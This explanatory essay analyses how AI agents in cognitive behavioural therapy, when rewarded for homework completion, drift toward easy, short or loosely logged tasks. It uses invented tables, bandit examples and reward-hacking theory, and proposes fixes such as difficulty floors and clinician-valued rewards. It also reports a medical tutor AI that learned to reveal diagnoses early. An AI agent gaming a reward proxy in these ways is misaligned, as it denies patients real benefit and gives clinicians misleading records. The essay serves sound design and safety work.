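# How CBT agents rewarded for homework completion can make homework too easy, and how to prevent it

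## Homework in CBT and why an agent might be rewarded for its completion

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a psychological treatment, mainly for depression and anxiety disorders, that works on the links between what people think, do and feel. Much of the work happens between sessions, through exercises called homework. At the end of a session, the therapist and patient agree on an exercise for the coming week, and they start the next session by reviewing how it went.

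An AI agent can now do part of this job by proposing exercises, sending reminders and logging the results. Its developers need a way to measure how well it chooses exercises, and the most convenient measure is the completion rate, the share of assigned homework recorded as done. An agent can raise that rate by helping patients through useful exercises, but also by assigning exercises that almost anyone would complete.

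### What patients do between sessions

*Supporting Homework Compliance in Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* (Tang and Kreindler, 2017) sorts homework into reading about the disorder (psychoeducation), self-assessment, and exercises specific to the disorder being treated. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) divides it more finely and adds skills practice (such as breathing exercises) and work on personal values.

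A thought record is a worksheet for noticing and examining an upsetting thought. In the version that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the patient writes down what happened, what they were thinking at the time, how they responded, and the evidence for and against the thought. A teenager who dreads a maths test might write "I will fail", then list one bad mark from last term as evidence for the thought and four decent marks as evidence against it.

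Scheduled activities are a form of homework used in behavioural activation, a treatment for low mood. Depressed people often stop doing things that used to give them pleasure or a sense of achievement. The homework is to plan one of those things for a set time, such as a walk with a friend on Thursday at six, and to do it whether or not the patient feels like it.

Exposure is planned contact with a feared situation, without escape, so that the patient learns from what happens. *Examining the Efficacy of a Telehealth-Based Virtual Reality Clinic in Treating Adults* tested phobia treatment by video call in adults who feared dogs, snakes or spiders. Their homework was to practise exposure for at least 30 minutes a day, first with virtual reality or with photos and videos, and later, when they said they were ready, with real animals. After each exercise, they reported their anxiety beforehand,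 at its peak and at the end.

Therapists assign homework because an hour a week is too little practice. In CBT for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), patients do most of their exposures at home. Where they practise also matters. Klein, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Practicing at Home During and Following Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, explain that exposure probably leaves the old association ("the dog will bite me") in memory and builds a competing one beside it. The old association can return in a new setting, so patients have to practise in many settings besides the clinic.

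### How much homework gets done

Patients skip much of their CBT homework. In studies of adolescents in CBT for depression, completion rates are about 50%, vary widely and tend to fall as treatment goes on, according to Wilansky, Eklund and colleagues (2016) in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Anxious and Depressed Youth*. For adults, Tang and Kreindler cite surveys in which practitioners put non-adherence at roughly 20% to 50%. Patients skip homework because they lack time or motivation, find the instructions unclear, or see no point in the task.

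Completion can be much lower for exposure homework. Participants in the phobia trial completed 375 of 1,482 assigned exercises, or 25.3%. Of the 46 who attended at least one session, only 16 ever did a real-life exposure as homework. *Safety and Efficacy of Modular Digital Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety* reports two app trials in which the tasks were audio lessons and interactive worksheets. The median participant finished 91% of the tasks in one trial and 85% in the other. The participants, disorders and ways of counting all differ, so the gap does not measure the effect of the task alone. Still, a program that chose tasks only by their logged completion rates would favor the audio lessons over exposure.

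### The evidence that tempts designers

Two meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier ones, make completion look like a good target. Deane, Kazantzis and Ronan (2000), in *Homework assignments in cognitive and behavioral therapy*, pooled 27 studies with 1,702 people. They found that assigning homework improved the outcome of therapy (r = .36) and that patients who did more of their homework improved more (r = .22). The update, *The Relationship Between Homework Compliance and Therapy Outcomes* (2010), pooled 23 later studies with 2,183 people and found a correlation of r = .26 between doing homework and improving, with a 95% confidence interval from .19 to .33.

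The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely a patient's improvement follows a straight-line relationship with the amount of homework they did. At 0 there is no such relationship, and at 1 homework predicts improvement perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in improvement that is associated with homework. For r = .26 that is about 7%, a small to medium effect by the conventions of psychology. The effect can be larger in digital treatment. *The effects of component‐specific treatment compliance in individually tailored internet‐based treatment* found that homework compliance explained 15% of the variation in how far depression symptoms fell.

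*Where Does Change Actually Happen in CBT?* (Freeman, 2026) gives figures from a different 2010 meta-analysis. In studies that held the therapy constant and varied only the homework, roughly 62% of patients improved with homework and 38% without. These percentages add up to 100, most likely because they were converted from a correlation of .24 by adding half the correlation to 50% for one group and subtracting it for the other. They are best read as an illustration of that correlation rather than as the actual shares of patients who improved.

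Patients who complete more homework tend to improve more, and trials that add homework to therapy suggest that part of this association is causal. Kazantzis, Whittington and colleagues (2016), in *Quantity and Quality of Homework Compliance*, found that both the amount of homework and its quality are associated with outcome, but an app can log the amount far more easily. It also gets a completion record every few days, whereas symptoms change slowly and questionnaires about them are noisy. Published advice to app designers seems to support rewarding completion too. Tang and Kreindler recommend that therapists and apps emphasise completion over outcome, because patients who look for quick relief become discouraged. This is sensible advice for encouraging patients, but the evidence for it does not show that completion is a good objective for a learning program.

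### How a program learns from a reward

The terms "agent" and "reward" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and feedback. The agent takes actions, such as assigning a thought record or an exposure, and after each one it receives a reward, which is a number. The rule it uses to choose its next action is called its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

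The simplest learner of this kind is a bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. It estimates the reward from each of a fixed set of options, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another in case the estimates are wrong. Fuller methods also account for the patient's current state and how today's choice affects later ones. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) lists these abilities among the advantages of reinforcement learning for digital health, where developers have applied it to tooth-brushing, physical activity and quitting smoking.

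An agent receives a completion reward when homework is logged as done. A team can create the same pressure without a learning algorithm by comparing two versions of an app and keeping the one with the higher completion rate.

Published designs come close to rewarding homework completion. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026), a review, lists CBT exercises among an agent's possible actions, and improved engagement, reduced craving and sustained abstinence among its possible rewards. It also calls for careful reward design and human oversight. The mathematical model in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) gives a fixed reward each time the patient adheres to a treatment recommendation, and subtracts a penalty when the patient's state falls low, to discourage choices that drive people away. The model assumes clinical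 guidance on the value of each recommendation, so an exposure could bring a larger reward than a leaflet. If every recommendation had the same value, the reward for adherence would be a completion reward.

Other systems already handle homework. In *CCD-CBT* (2026), a group of cooperating AI agents that conducts CBT sessions, one agent assigns behavioural experiments, which are small real-life tests of a belief, as homework. In *MACBT* (2026), a similar system that reports to a clinician, one agent designs the experiments and tracks whether the patient carries them out. Tracking completion is not the same as rewarding it, but once a system holds such a record, a developer can turn it into a reward with very little extra work.

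### Why the correlation does not justify the reward

In the studies behind the meta-analyses, clinicians assigned homework that they expected to help, whether they chose the tasks themselves or took them from a treatment manual. The correlation therefore compares patients who did more of this homework with patients who did less. It does not compare one task with another, which is the choice the agent makes.

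*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines this problem in general terms. Its base policy is the way decisions are made before any optimisation. A proxy reward is one that correlates with the true goal across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. In one test, an agent gave insulin in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracked the patient's health, while the proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. The two rewards correlated under the base policy, but after training on the proxy alone, the true reward fell from about −73,000 to about −599,000.

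*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) traces the damage to the definition of a correlated proxy, which lets the proxy and the true goal diverge without limit in situations the base policy never reaches. In CBT, the base policy is clinicians' usual practice. Few clinicians would assign a one-line thought record in week eight, or a two-minute look at a photograph to a patient ready to meet a real dog. The meta-analyses can therefore contain little data on such tasks, yet a completion reward favours them if patients finish them. This argument is an analogy from simulations, because there is little direct evidence from deployed CBT agents.

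Studies of patients show that the correlation depends on the task. Pine, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Homework adherence in exposure-based CBT for youth with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, followed 137 young people through ten sessions. Adherence in sessions 6 to 10, when homework was mostly exposures, predicted how fast OCD symptoms fell. Adherence in sessions 2 to 5, when homework was mostly reading, planning and cognitive exercises, did not. Timing may explain some of this difference, because patients who are already getting better may find late homework easier to do. Still, an agent that kept patients on the early kind of homework could achieve a high completion rate even though completing that homework did not predict faster improvement in this sample. Klein and colleagues found only three studies of the question in anxious children, none of which linked compliance to outcome. They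 suggest one possible reason is that some assignments engage the mechanism that produces change and others may not.

The correlation can also disappear when therapists fit homework to what the patient will do. *Patients’ Outcome Expectations Matter in Psychological Interventions for Patients with Diabetes* reports no association between homework compliance and improvement in depressive symptoms among patients in CBT. One of several explanations it offers, but does not test, is that therapists may have varied the amount of homework according to each patient's needs and willingness. A completion reward would push an agent to make the same adjustment systematically, but based only on willingness.

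An agent might raise completion without changing the tasks, through reminders or clearer instructions. The extra completions would then be of the same kind that the meta-analyses counted, which is a good reason to ask how an agent raised its rate before objecting to the increase. But even when the tasks are unchanged, more activity does not guarantee more improvement. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* reports a randomised trial with patients in which an AI support tool increased engagement with therapeutic exercises and materials but, over six weeks of self-directed use, did not improve clinical outcomes compared with digital workbooks.

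### Four ways to inflate completion

Suppose a patient who fears dogs is ready for the homework of standing two metres from a friend's dog for thirty minutes without leaving. An agent can make a recorded completion more likely in four ways.

1. Assign an easier task. The patient stands across the street from the dog.
2. Assign a shorter task. The patient stays for five minutes, perhaps leaving before the fear has had time to change.
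3. Assign a task with less therapeutic content, meaning less of the part that should produce change. The patient spends the thirty minutes reading about dog behaviour and meets no dog.
4. Apply a looser test of what counts as done. The patient walks away after one minute, or merely passes a dog on the way to work, and the log says "completed".

Therapists often make tasks easier and shorter for good reasons. Tang and Kreindler recommend simple, short tasks at the start of treatment. Standing across the street from a dog is still an exposure, while reading about dogs is not an exposure, however long it takes. The list therefore needs separate entries for difficulty and therapeutic content, although one change can have several of the listed effects at once.

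A looser test of completion changes only the record, not the assignment. It may be the hardest of the four to notice, because a clinician who reviews the assigned tasks will find nothing wrong with them. Wang and colleagues note that therapists already often struggle to keep track of what they assigned and whether the patient did it. A clinical psychologist whom Freeman interviewed describes teenagers who do an exposure task only because they happen to be in the setting, without intending it as practice. A therapist can ask about that in the next session, but a tick box records only that the task was done, and a bandit that learns from the tick box will favour whichever tasks collect the most ticks.

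## What a completion reward favours, and how other rewards change it

We can compare rewards exactly by using an example with invented numbers. Possible homework for the patient who fears dogs falls into five levels of difficulty. Benefit means lasting progress against the phobia, measured in arbitrary points. Homework that the patient does not do has no benefit.

| Level | Homework | Chance of completion | Benefit if completed | Expected benefit |
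|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look at a photo of a dog for two minutes | .95 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | Watch a dog from across the street | .85 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Stand ten metres from a friend's dog | .70 | 2 | 1.40 |
| 4 | Stand two metres from the dog for thirty minutes | .50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Stroke the dog | .25 | 4 | 1.00 |

Expected benefit is the patient's average gain each time the agent assigns a given level. It equals the chance of completion multiplied by the benefit of completing, so at level 4 it is .50 × 3 = 1.50. If the agent earns 1 point per completion, its average reward equals the chance of completion, which is highest at level 1. The patient's expected benefit at level 1 is about an eighth of that at level 4. Over ten weekly assignments, level 1 produces on average 9.5 completions and 1.9 points of benefit, while level 4 produces 5 completions and 15 points.

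### How a bandit arrives at level 1

Suppose a clinic uses one bandit for many patients like this one. It stores the average reward so far at each of the five levels, and starts by assigning every level ten times. On average, patients complete 9.5 of the ten assignments at level 1, 8.5 at level 2, 7 at level 3, 5 at level 4 and 2.5 at level 5. With so few trials, level 2 may lead for a while by chance. After a hundred trials of each level, level 1 is very probably ahead.

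From then on, the bandit assigns the level with the highest average nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random among all five. The completion rate rises to 92%, from 65% when the bandit tried all levels equally. Average benefit falls from 0.99 points to 0.27, which a chart of completions would not show.

The program compares five averages, none of which contains any information about benefit. It can favour easy homework without any concept of difficulty or any aim to deceive.

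### When easy homework is the right choice

An easy task is better for the patient than a hard one if patients complete it often enough to make up for its smaller benefit. Patients complete level 1 homework 1.9 times as often as level 4 homework (.95 / .50), so level 1 would be the better choice if level 4 homework helped less than 1.9 times as much when completed. In the table, it helps 15 times as much. If the five benefits ranged only from 1.0 to 1.2, level 1 would be best and a completion reward would favour it. The benefits could be that close for a set of mood logs that differ only in length, but this is much less plausible for homework that ranges from a photo of a dog to a real dog.

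Dropout is the other reason to assign easier homework. If treatment lasts ten weeks and each missed homework carries a 20% chance that the patient quits, staying at level 3 earns a total of 10.8 points, compared with 9.8 at level 4 and 1.8 at level 1. The best level therefore drops from 4 to 3. Even if every missed homework ended the treatment, the best level would be 2, which would earn slightly more than level 3 and far more than level 1, at 1.5 points.

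Level 1 is the best choice only if harder homework makes patients quit whether or not they complete it. If nobody quit at level 1, then for level 1 to be best, about 45% of patients would have to quit each week at level 2, 74% at level 3, 79% at level 4 and 53% at level 5. With these benefits, the risk of dropout justifies easier homework, but rarely the easiest level.

There is some evidence that harder requests cost more goodwill. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* models a patient's capacity to engage with treatment as a number that changes after each request:

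next capacity = a × current capacity + effect of being asked + effect of doing it + noise

The chance that the patient does the task rises with this capacity. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* fits the model to data from a trial in which 16 people received hourly prompts at work to stand up or take a short walk. Receiving a prompt lowered capacity, and the prompt to walk lowered it more than the prompt to stand. Following a prompt appeared to raise capacity. These estimates are uncertain, and the trial tested neither CBT nor this model.

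In simulations built on the fitted model, the best choice was sometimes a motivating message that itself earned no reward, because it made later adherence more likely. A simple bandit never learns to make this choice because it optimises only the immediate reward. Designers who worry about dropout can penalise it in the reward, as this model does, rather than rely on completion as a proxy.

### Setting a floor

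A difficulty floor is the lowest difficulty that the agent may assign without a clinician's approval. With a floor at level 3, an agent with a completion reward chooses among levels 3, 4 and 5 and settles on level 3. The patient then gains 1.40 points, which is 93% of the best possible result.

The floor does not change the incentive, so the agent stays at the lowest level allowed and has no reason to move up as the patient improves. It can also still shorten the task or record a partial attempt as complete. A floor can also be too high. At level 5, it would cut the benefit to 1.00.

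A single floor won't suit every patient either. A second, more fearful patient might have completion chances of .90, .65, .30, .10 and .02, with the same benefits as before. The expected benefits would then be 0.18, 0.65, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.08, making level 2 the best choice. A floor at level 4 would be ideal for the first patient, but the second would miss nine assignments in ten and get less than half the expected benefit of level 2.

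Simulated tutors provide the closest test of a floor. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to teach programming to simulated students. The agents could choose from eight actions, including "encourage", which raised engagement most but taught nothing, and "challenge", which demanded the most thought. An agent rewarded only for engagement chose "encourage" 25.8% of the time and "challenge" 1.3% of the time.

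The constrained agent had to keep the average demand of its last ten actions above a minimum and could not skip prerequisites. Its reward also combined engagement with mastery. The agent used encouragement 12.2% of the time and a challenge 8.6%. Because the minimum applied to an average, the agent could still occasionally choose an undemanding action, which would suit a CBT patient after a bad week.

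Olukola and Rahimi measure the damage with an index that multiplies the reward an agent collects by how badly it breaks three rules. The constraints lowered this index from 0.317 to 0.102 for the same reward. But one of the three rules is the floor itself, so the constrained agent was bound to do well on that part. The difference in what the simulated students learned was not statistically significant. The simulation is good evidence that a floor changes what an agent assigns but weak evidence that it improves results.

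A floor should apply while the agent learns. In *MC-CPO*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) gave a simulated tutor a choice between an action that earned 1 point but taught nothing and a useful action that earned 0.6. Trained without a limit, the tutor almost always took the useless action. When they blocked that action only after training, the tutor collected almost no reward because it had never learned to use the alternative. A tutor trained with the limit learned the useful action and collected 0.6. The researchers designed this case to make the problem as stark as possible. The five-level bandit would do better because it keeps an estimate for every level and would switch to level 3.

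### Paying more for harder homework

A designer can also multiply the completion reward by the difficulty level, or by a power of it. The table shows the average reward for each version.

| Level | Completion × level | Completion × level² | Completion × level⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 3.40 | 13.60 |
| 3 | **2.10** | 6.30 | 56.70 |
| 4 | 2.00 | **8.00** | 128.00 |
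| 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | **156.25** |

Multiplying the reward by the level leads the agent to level 3, and multiplying it by the level squared leads to level 4, the best for this patient. Using the fourth power leads to level 5, where the patient fails three out of four assignments and gains 1.00 point on average, less than with a floor at level 3. Any power between about 1.2 and 3.1 leads to level 4, so the designer doesn't have to choose the power exactly.

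One clear advantage of weights over a floor is that they adjust to the patient. For the second, more fearful patient, multiplying by the level leads to level 2, which is again the best. Squaring the level leads to level 3, which is only 0.05 points worse.

These weights are unreliable because level numbers only rank the tasks by difficulty. Level 4 is harder than level 2, but not necessarily twice as hard or twice as useful. If the clinic numbered the same five tasks from 6 to 10, multiplying by the level would make the agent assign the first patient the task now called level 2. Weights also make a wrongly recorded completion earn more at higher levels. With squared weights, it earns 1 point at level 1 and 25 points at level 5. If lenient logging raised the recorded completion rate at level 5 from 25% to 40%, the agent would assign level 5 and overload the patient.

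A more direct approach is to ask clinicians how many points each task is worth and give the agent that many when the patient completes it. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* assumes clinicians can provide these values. If the values are correct, the reward equals the expected benefit and the agent chooses level 4. In this example, even fairly large errors wouldn't change that choice. The agent would choose level 5 only if clinicians valued it at more than 6 points instead of 4, or level 1 only if they valued it at more than 1.58 instead of 0.2. In the paper's simulations, however, varying the value of one treatment from half to twice that of the other made the better of two fixed policies the worse one.

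Some teams would rather add a second goal to the reward. If the reward weighted completion and measured benefit equally, the agent would choose level 3 in the example. The scale matters here too. If the team recorded benefit from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 4, the agent would choose level 2 under the same equal weights.

This happened in a less obvious way to one of the simulated tutors. Olukola and Rahimi gave an agent a reward with 50% of the weight on mastery, 30% on engagement and 20% on choosing suitable actions. It chose encouragement 32.6% of the time, more often than the agent rewarded for engagement alone. The weights are misleading because the paper multiplies engagement by 3 and mastery by 100 before combining them. An encouragement could earn 0.3 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.72 points for engagement, while a typical mastery gain of about 0.01 earned 0.5 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5 points. Before trusting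 a mixed reward, a designer should work out what a typical action of each kind would earn.

### Paying for measured improvement

The obvious reward for an agent meant to benefit patients is their improvement, but many digital health programs reward something that can be measured sooner. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review, notes that adaptive support for chronic illness often rewards a short-term behaviour, and that optimising this behaviour may or may not improve lasting health. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) advises teams to state openly that such a reward is a proxy and to ask whether it suits the behaviour they want. Its own team expected that their reward might lead the algorithm to send too few messages late in the study, but accepted this because too many messages would tire people.

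Measured improvement is a noisy reward. Suppose the clinic scores symptoms every week with a random error of 3 points (one standard deviation), which is also an invented figure. Two levels count as distinguishable here when the difference between their averages is twice its standard error. A bandit rewarded for completion then needs about 6 assignments at each level to distinguish level 1 from level 4, while a bandit rewarded for symptom improvement needs about 47. To distinguish level 3 from level 4, the bandit rewarded for symptom improvement needs roughly 8,400 at each level.

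Choosing level 3 instead of level 4 reduces the patient's improvement by 0.10 points a week, whereas choosing level 1 reduces it by 1.31. If the program pools data across patients, it can use measured improvement to rule out level 1 long before it can tell whether level 3 or level 4 is better. Ten weeks of scores from one patient would not be enough to rule out level 1.

ADAPT, a planned nine-month trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients, shows the difficulty in practice. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's agent, which decides twice a day from Monday to Saturday whether to send a suggestion to be active. Its reward comes from a weekly questionnaire about how the patient feels about physical activity, so twelve decisions share one score. The program has to estimate the full score when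 patients skip the questionnaire, as they sometimes do, and in some weeks when the trial asks only three of the questionnaire's twelve questions.

The researchers tried several designs on simulated patients modelled on 28 people from an earlier trial. The standard learner did no better than sending suggestions at random. One version did better than random, and it relied partly on reward redistribution, which divides the weekly score among the twelve decisions according to what followed each one, such as the number of steps the patient took. The gain was small unless the researchers gave the suggestions a stronger effect in the simulator than the earlier trial implied.

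A CBT team could divide a weekly symptom score among exercises in the same way, but it would have to choose carefully which signals guide the division. If the main signal is whether the patient completed each exercise, the program will credit the exercises that patients complete most, and the agent will again have an incentive to make homework too easy.

What the score measures matters as much as how noisy it is. Standing near a dog is frightening, so an agent rewarded for low anxiety right after each exercise would go back to assigning the photo. The score has to reflect what the patient can do later, outside the exercise.

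### Paying for learning progress

Another option is to measure a skill before and after an exercise and reward the change. In CBT, the skill might be how close the patient can stand to a dog. Looking at a photo of a dog for the tenth time would earn nothing, since the patient has nothing left to learn from it.

*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains an AI tutor with a reward of this kind, the normalised learning gain:

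gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

Dividing a student's gain by the room left for improvement makes students with different starting points comparable, but it also magnifies errors near the maximum score. If the maximum is 1, a chance rise from 0.95 to 0.98 counts as a gain of 0.6, while a real improvement from 0.2 to 0.4 counts as only 0.25. In CBT, such a reward could favour practising what the patient already does well.

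The tutor must also pass two checks, which a language model applies to the conversation. Everything the tutor tells the student must be correct, and it must not give away the solution. Leaving the student only trivial work counts as giving away the solution. The second check is therefore close to a rule against homework that is too easy, and the tutor must pass it even when the learning gain is high.

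Another tutor shows why such a check is useful. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) describes an AI that teaches groups of medical students by asking questions. In early experiments, its developers rewarded it when the students reached the correct diagnosis, and it learned to tell them the diagnosis too soon, so they could succeed without any reasoning. In response, the developers scored teaching and safety separately, and made the penalty for critical failures one that good teaching scores could not offset.

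Rewarding progress does not guarantee active practice. When Olukola and Rahimi rewarded their simulated tutor for mastery alone, it nearly stopped encouraging the student (1.9% of actions). But 67.5% of its actions were explanations, which require little work from the student, and only 9.4% were exercises or challenges. In their simulator, explaining reliably raised the mastery score. Similarly, a CBT agent rewarded for scores on a quiz about phobias could assign reading instead of exposure.

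A progress reward can also fail to measure whether the progress lasts. Hallmark (2026), in *PedagoReLearn*, trained an agent that chose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing for a simulated student who never forgot anything. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 0.2 for each wrong quiz answer, and earned 1 point for each correct answer and 500 when the student mastered every concept.

The agent learned to reach mastery in about 25 or 26 steps, depending on how much detail it had about the student, compared with 37.33 for a fixed rotation of the three actions. It also came to favour quizzes slightly. They made up 36.1% to 38.6% of its actions, compared with a third in the rotation, while reviews made up about 30%. Hallmark attributes the preference for quizzes to the immediate point for a correct answer, which cancels the penalty for the step.

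The shift is too small to count as a dramatic case of reward hacking, and because the experiment had no real students, it cannot show whether anyone learned less. It does show why the designer's omissions matter. The simulated student never forgot, so the agent had no incentive to use review to keep knowledge fresh. A CBT agent trained on a patient model without relapse would have just as little incentive to assign practice in new places.

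### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards along the way so that an agent learns faster. Done carelessly, it changes what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form that avoids this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The function Φ, called the potential, assigns a number to every state. For a CBT agent, it could be an estimate of how well the patient copes with dogs. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gets a bonus when the patient's coping improves and loses it if the coping gets worse again.

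The extra terms cancel because, after discounting, the amount added for reaching a state one week is subtracted for leaving it the next. If γ is below 1, the potential is bounded and treatment has no fixed end, the discounted additions sum to −Φ(first state). The agent cannot change the first state, so the policy that was best before is still best.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other addition may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. For instance, a bonus for every improvement with no deduction for setbacks could reward an agent repeatedly for losing and regaining the same progress. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends the result by showing that, even with certain kinds of knowledge about the environment, no other additions are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Other researchers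 have allowed the potential to depend on the action and on time.

Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping can't fix a completion reward that favours easy homework. If level 1 was the best choice under the old reward, it remains the best after shaping, however well the potential describes the patient's progress. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains this by showing that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without it that starts from different estimates. Shaping can raise the agent's initial estimate for level 4, but enough data on completions will correct it.

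Because real treatment ends, the additions do not cancel completely, and what remains includes the potential of the last state. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential to zero when treatment ends. Otherwise the agent also earns points for the patient's final condition.

If the potential measures accumulated benefit exactly and there is no discounting, forgetting to set the potential to zero adds the expected benefit to the completion reward each week. The totals for the five levels are then 1.14, 1.70, 2.10, 2.00 and 1.25, so the agent moves to level 3, which has the highest total. The mistake helps the patient because it makes shaping reward progress. A team that wants to reward progress should do so deliberately and check its measure with that use in mind.

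Even with a sound target, shaping may add little. In the ADAPT simulations, Liu and colleagues used the patient's view of how useful the app was as the shaping potential. Shaping did better than random suggestions only when combined with reward redistribution.

### Why a good ranking of tasks is still not enough

In the example, squaring the level in the reward ranks all five levels in the same order as expected benefit: 4, 3, 5, 2, 1. The theory of reward hacking explains why a designer still cannot let an agent maximise this reward without limits.

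Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some pair of policies A and B satisfies both of these conditions:

J_proxy(A) < J_proxy(B) and J_true(A) > J_true(B)

Switching from policy A to policy B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. When the proxy is a completion reward, A can be "always assign level 4" and B can be "always assign level 1".

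In one of their examples, a robot should clean three equally important rooms. If its owner pays for only two of them, no choice of rooms earns more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the owner pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, but is worth less. Whether a reward can safely leave something out depends on how much the omitted parts are worth together.

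The central theorem applies when the agent can use any policy, including those that choose at random. The two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The squared reward meets neither condition. Suppose policy A always assigns level 3, while policy B assigns level 4 in 80% of cases and level 1 in the rest. B earns more than A on the squared reward (6.59 against 6.30) but gives the patient fewer points on average (1.24 against 1.40). An agent that is still learning could move from A to B and appear to improve.

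Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that a hackable reward will not always lead to hacking. With the squared reward, an agent that learned perfectly would still end at level 4. Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison with a base policy, here clinicians' usual practice, is less strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it as an inequality:

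J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

Suppose clinicians currently assign levels 3 and 4 equally often, for an average benefit of 1.45. Completion and benefit correlate at about .95 across individual assignments, because skipped homework brings no benefit. Maximising completion still cuts the benefit to 0.19, so even a correlation far higher than any in the homework studies would not protect the patient. With a floor at level 3, the benefit is 1.40, slightly below the clinicians' 1.45.

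Economists found a related problem in paying employees. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an employer can measure only one part of a job well, strong incentives for that part draw effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may neglect whatever the tests leave out. Weaker incentives can then work better, and sometimes a fixed wage is best. In CBT, completion is the part that is easy to measure.

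The analogy fails for a fixed wage. A salaried teacher still has professional standards and cares about the pupils, but a bandit that receives the same reward whatever it does has no basis for choosing, so something else has to guide it. Choosing at random would give the first patient 0.99 points on average.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must limit either the policies an agent can choose or how hard it optimises. A floor limits the policies. A designer can also use completion as a limit instead of a target, with a rule such as "assign the hardest level that this patient completes at least half the time". Once a patient completes half of their homework at some level, the agent then gains nothing by making it easier. In the invented example, this rule gives level 4 to the first patient and level 2 to the second, the best level for each. The threshold of one half is arbitrary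 and would need testing with patients.

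## Checking a design for a built-in preference for easy tasks

The dog example listed the benefit of each task. Real designs don't, so a reviewer usually can't calculate in advance which task an agent will favour. But a preference for easy tasks is often visible in the reward formula, in a sentence in the prompt (the written instructions a developer gives a language model), or in the rule for what happens when a patient says no. A reviewer can look for it in three steps.

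1. Find out what earns reward. List every number the developers try to raise, including any they use to filter training data or to choose between versions. Then work out the score for the least useful thing a patient could do.
2. Find out what ends a negotiation. When a patient refuses a task, check what the agent changes in its next offer, how far it may go, and what allows it to stop.
3. Find out what the evaluation leaves out. Imagine that the agent replaced every task with a much easier one, and check which of the reported scores would fall.

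These steps also work on systems that have no completion reward. MyBehaviorCBP is an app that learned from real people's daily activity. ODRA and DMT-CBT use language models to write artificial therapy sessions, and their developers trained neither on homework completion.

### A reward for easy minutes

Rabbi, Aung and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Mobile Phone–Based Auto-Personalized Physical Activity Recommendations*, describe MyBehaviorCBP, a phone app that suggested physical activity to people with chronic back pain. Regular activity helps with this kind of pain, but many people come to fear that moving will make it worse, and they avoid it. The app used the phone's sensors to find things a person already did, such as walking from the office to the bus stop, and suggested continuing them or changing them slightly. A bandit chose among the suggestions, using this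 reward for each one at the end of the day:

reward = minutes done × easiness, where easiness = 1 / energy cost

This table gives energy use in metabolic equivalents (METs). Sitting still uses about 1 MET. The other values are round figures chosen for illustration, about 3 METs for walking and 6 for a gym session.

| Activity in one day | Minutes | Energy cost | Reward by the basic formula | Reward with the exception for sitting |
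|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting at a desk | 480 | 1 | 480 | 8 |
| Walking | 30 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Gym exercise | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Under the basic formula, sitting wins by a huge margin because it is the easiest thing people do and they do it for most of the day. An app for getting people to move would have learned to recommend staying in the chair. Rabbi and colleagues saw this in the formula and added an exception:

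reward for sitting = minutes sitting × easiness of walking × 3/60

An hour of sitting now earns as much as a three-minute walk, and the app turns that hour of sitting into a suggestion to walk for three minutes every hour.

The exception removes the absurd result, but a smaller problem remains because the formula still counts minutes of sitting, not of walking breaks. The paper sets the minutes to zero when a person does not adopt a suggestion, but it does not explain how the app applies this to a short break within an hour at a desk. If the app did not check for the breaks, the suggestion would still earn its points when the person never stood up. A reviewer who found this in a CBT agent should ask what the log would contain for a patient who did nothing.

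The exception also leaves the preference for light activity in place. With these figures, half an hour at the gym uses four times the energy of a fifteen-minute walk but earns the same reward. Unlike a completion reward, this reward grows with time spent, so making a walk shorter does not increase it.

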